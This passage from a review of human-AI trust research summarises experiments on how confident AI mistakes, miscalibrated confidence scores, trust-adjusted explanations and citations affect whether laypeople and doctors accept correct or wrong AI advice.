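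A control group saw ordinary scores throughout. Another group saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with scores between 0.7 and 1, then 45 more ordinary questions. The study's description of its data implies about 30 people in each group. After the five wrong answers, the second group bet about 5 cents per question and gained 4.0 cents, while the control group bet 7 cents and gained 5.2. Five right answers with very low scores reduced the gain slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

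When the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes, a single one did not significantly lower bets, but three did. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five mistakes had largely recovered their ability to use the scores, judging 90% of answers correctly compared with 92% for people who had seen none. They were still less willing to rely on the scores, betting 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

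Part of the loss arises because the game's scores were unusually informative, and people lose more by distrusting such scores than by distrusting typical ones. On ordinary questions, right answers had scores between 0.45 and 0.85 and wrong ones between 0.20 and 0.55. Every answer above 0.55 was right, so a score of 0.7 was 30 points too low, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call these scores calibrated. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.75 for GPT-3.5's own confidence in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

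The mistakes stopped after five questions, so caution afterward cost users money. It would have saved them money if the mistakes had come from a lasting change in the data. A user who has just seen several confident mistakes can't easily tell whether the problem is temporary or lasting.

Overconfident scores can make people rely on a system too much or too little. In one experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and in another it led them to reject more correct advice. In both experiments, the AI's help improved people's accuracy less as a result.

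### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to correct both errors by changing what the AI shows when a user's trust is very low or very high. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their own. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

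Most of the experiments used a simulated AI with calibrated scores. One version for the science questions was overconfident by about 8 points on average, according to the formula that produced its scores. This is mild compared with many errors that researchers have measured in real models.

Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. When they disagreed with it at first, they switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

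The researchers then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In cases of initial disagreement, the supporting explanations improved final accuracy by 10% to 19% when trust was low, and the reasons for doubt improved it by 8% to 20% when trust was high. Showing either kind of explanation on every question generally helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when trust was high.

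Supporting explanations helped most when the AI was overconfident, which was also when people's trust was most often low. People had apparently learned from the AI's inflated scores to reject correct answers.

A test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 laypeople in each condition gave similar results:

| Disagreements at low or high trust | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
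| Final answers that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right answers from the model that people rejected (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers from the model that people accepted (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These experiments don't show whether a confidence score helps, because the AI displayed one in every condition. The method also relies on information that an ordinary system lacks, because people in the experiments learned the right answer after every problem and then rated their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead estimated trust from people's behavior and the AI's record, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings.

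### Doctors and persuasive mistakes

Expertise gives people a better chance of catching a mistake, but does not reliably protect them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was simulated, but the sequence resembles a system passing a check on familiar cases and then failing on new ones.

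Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a working system that shows citations with its answers instead of confidence scores. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with the system's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

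The citations were a useful signal of accuracy. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported the system's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But physicians were also more likely to give up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 where no citation seemed to support the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the citations may not explain the difference, because a persuasive wrong answer might have led physicians both to see support in the citation and to change their minds. A high confidence score might have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test one.

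Clinicians' confidence may not drop when an AI system is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI system were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. Trainee doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, mostly said that language models reduced their uncertainty by confirming what they already thought. One said this was sometimes "a false sense of security". Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably prevent errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

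None of these experiments compared questions that were familiar to the model with unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether people would discount a high score on an unfamiliar question. The closest evidence comes from a version of the betting game that mixed trivia with mathematics, in which the AI made confident mistakes on only one type of question. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so people partly learned where the scores were unreliable but also became more cautious where they were still reliable. These players had help that most users lack, because the game labeled each question's type and showed after every bet whether the AI was right.
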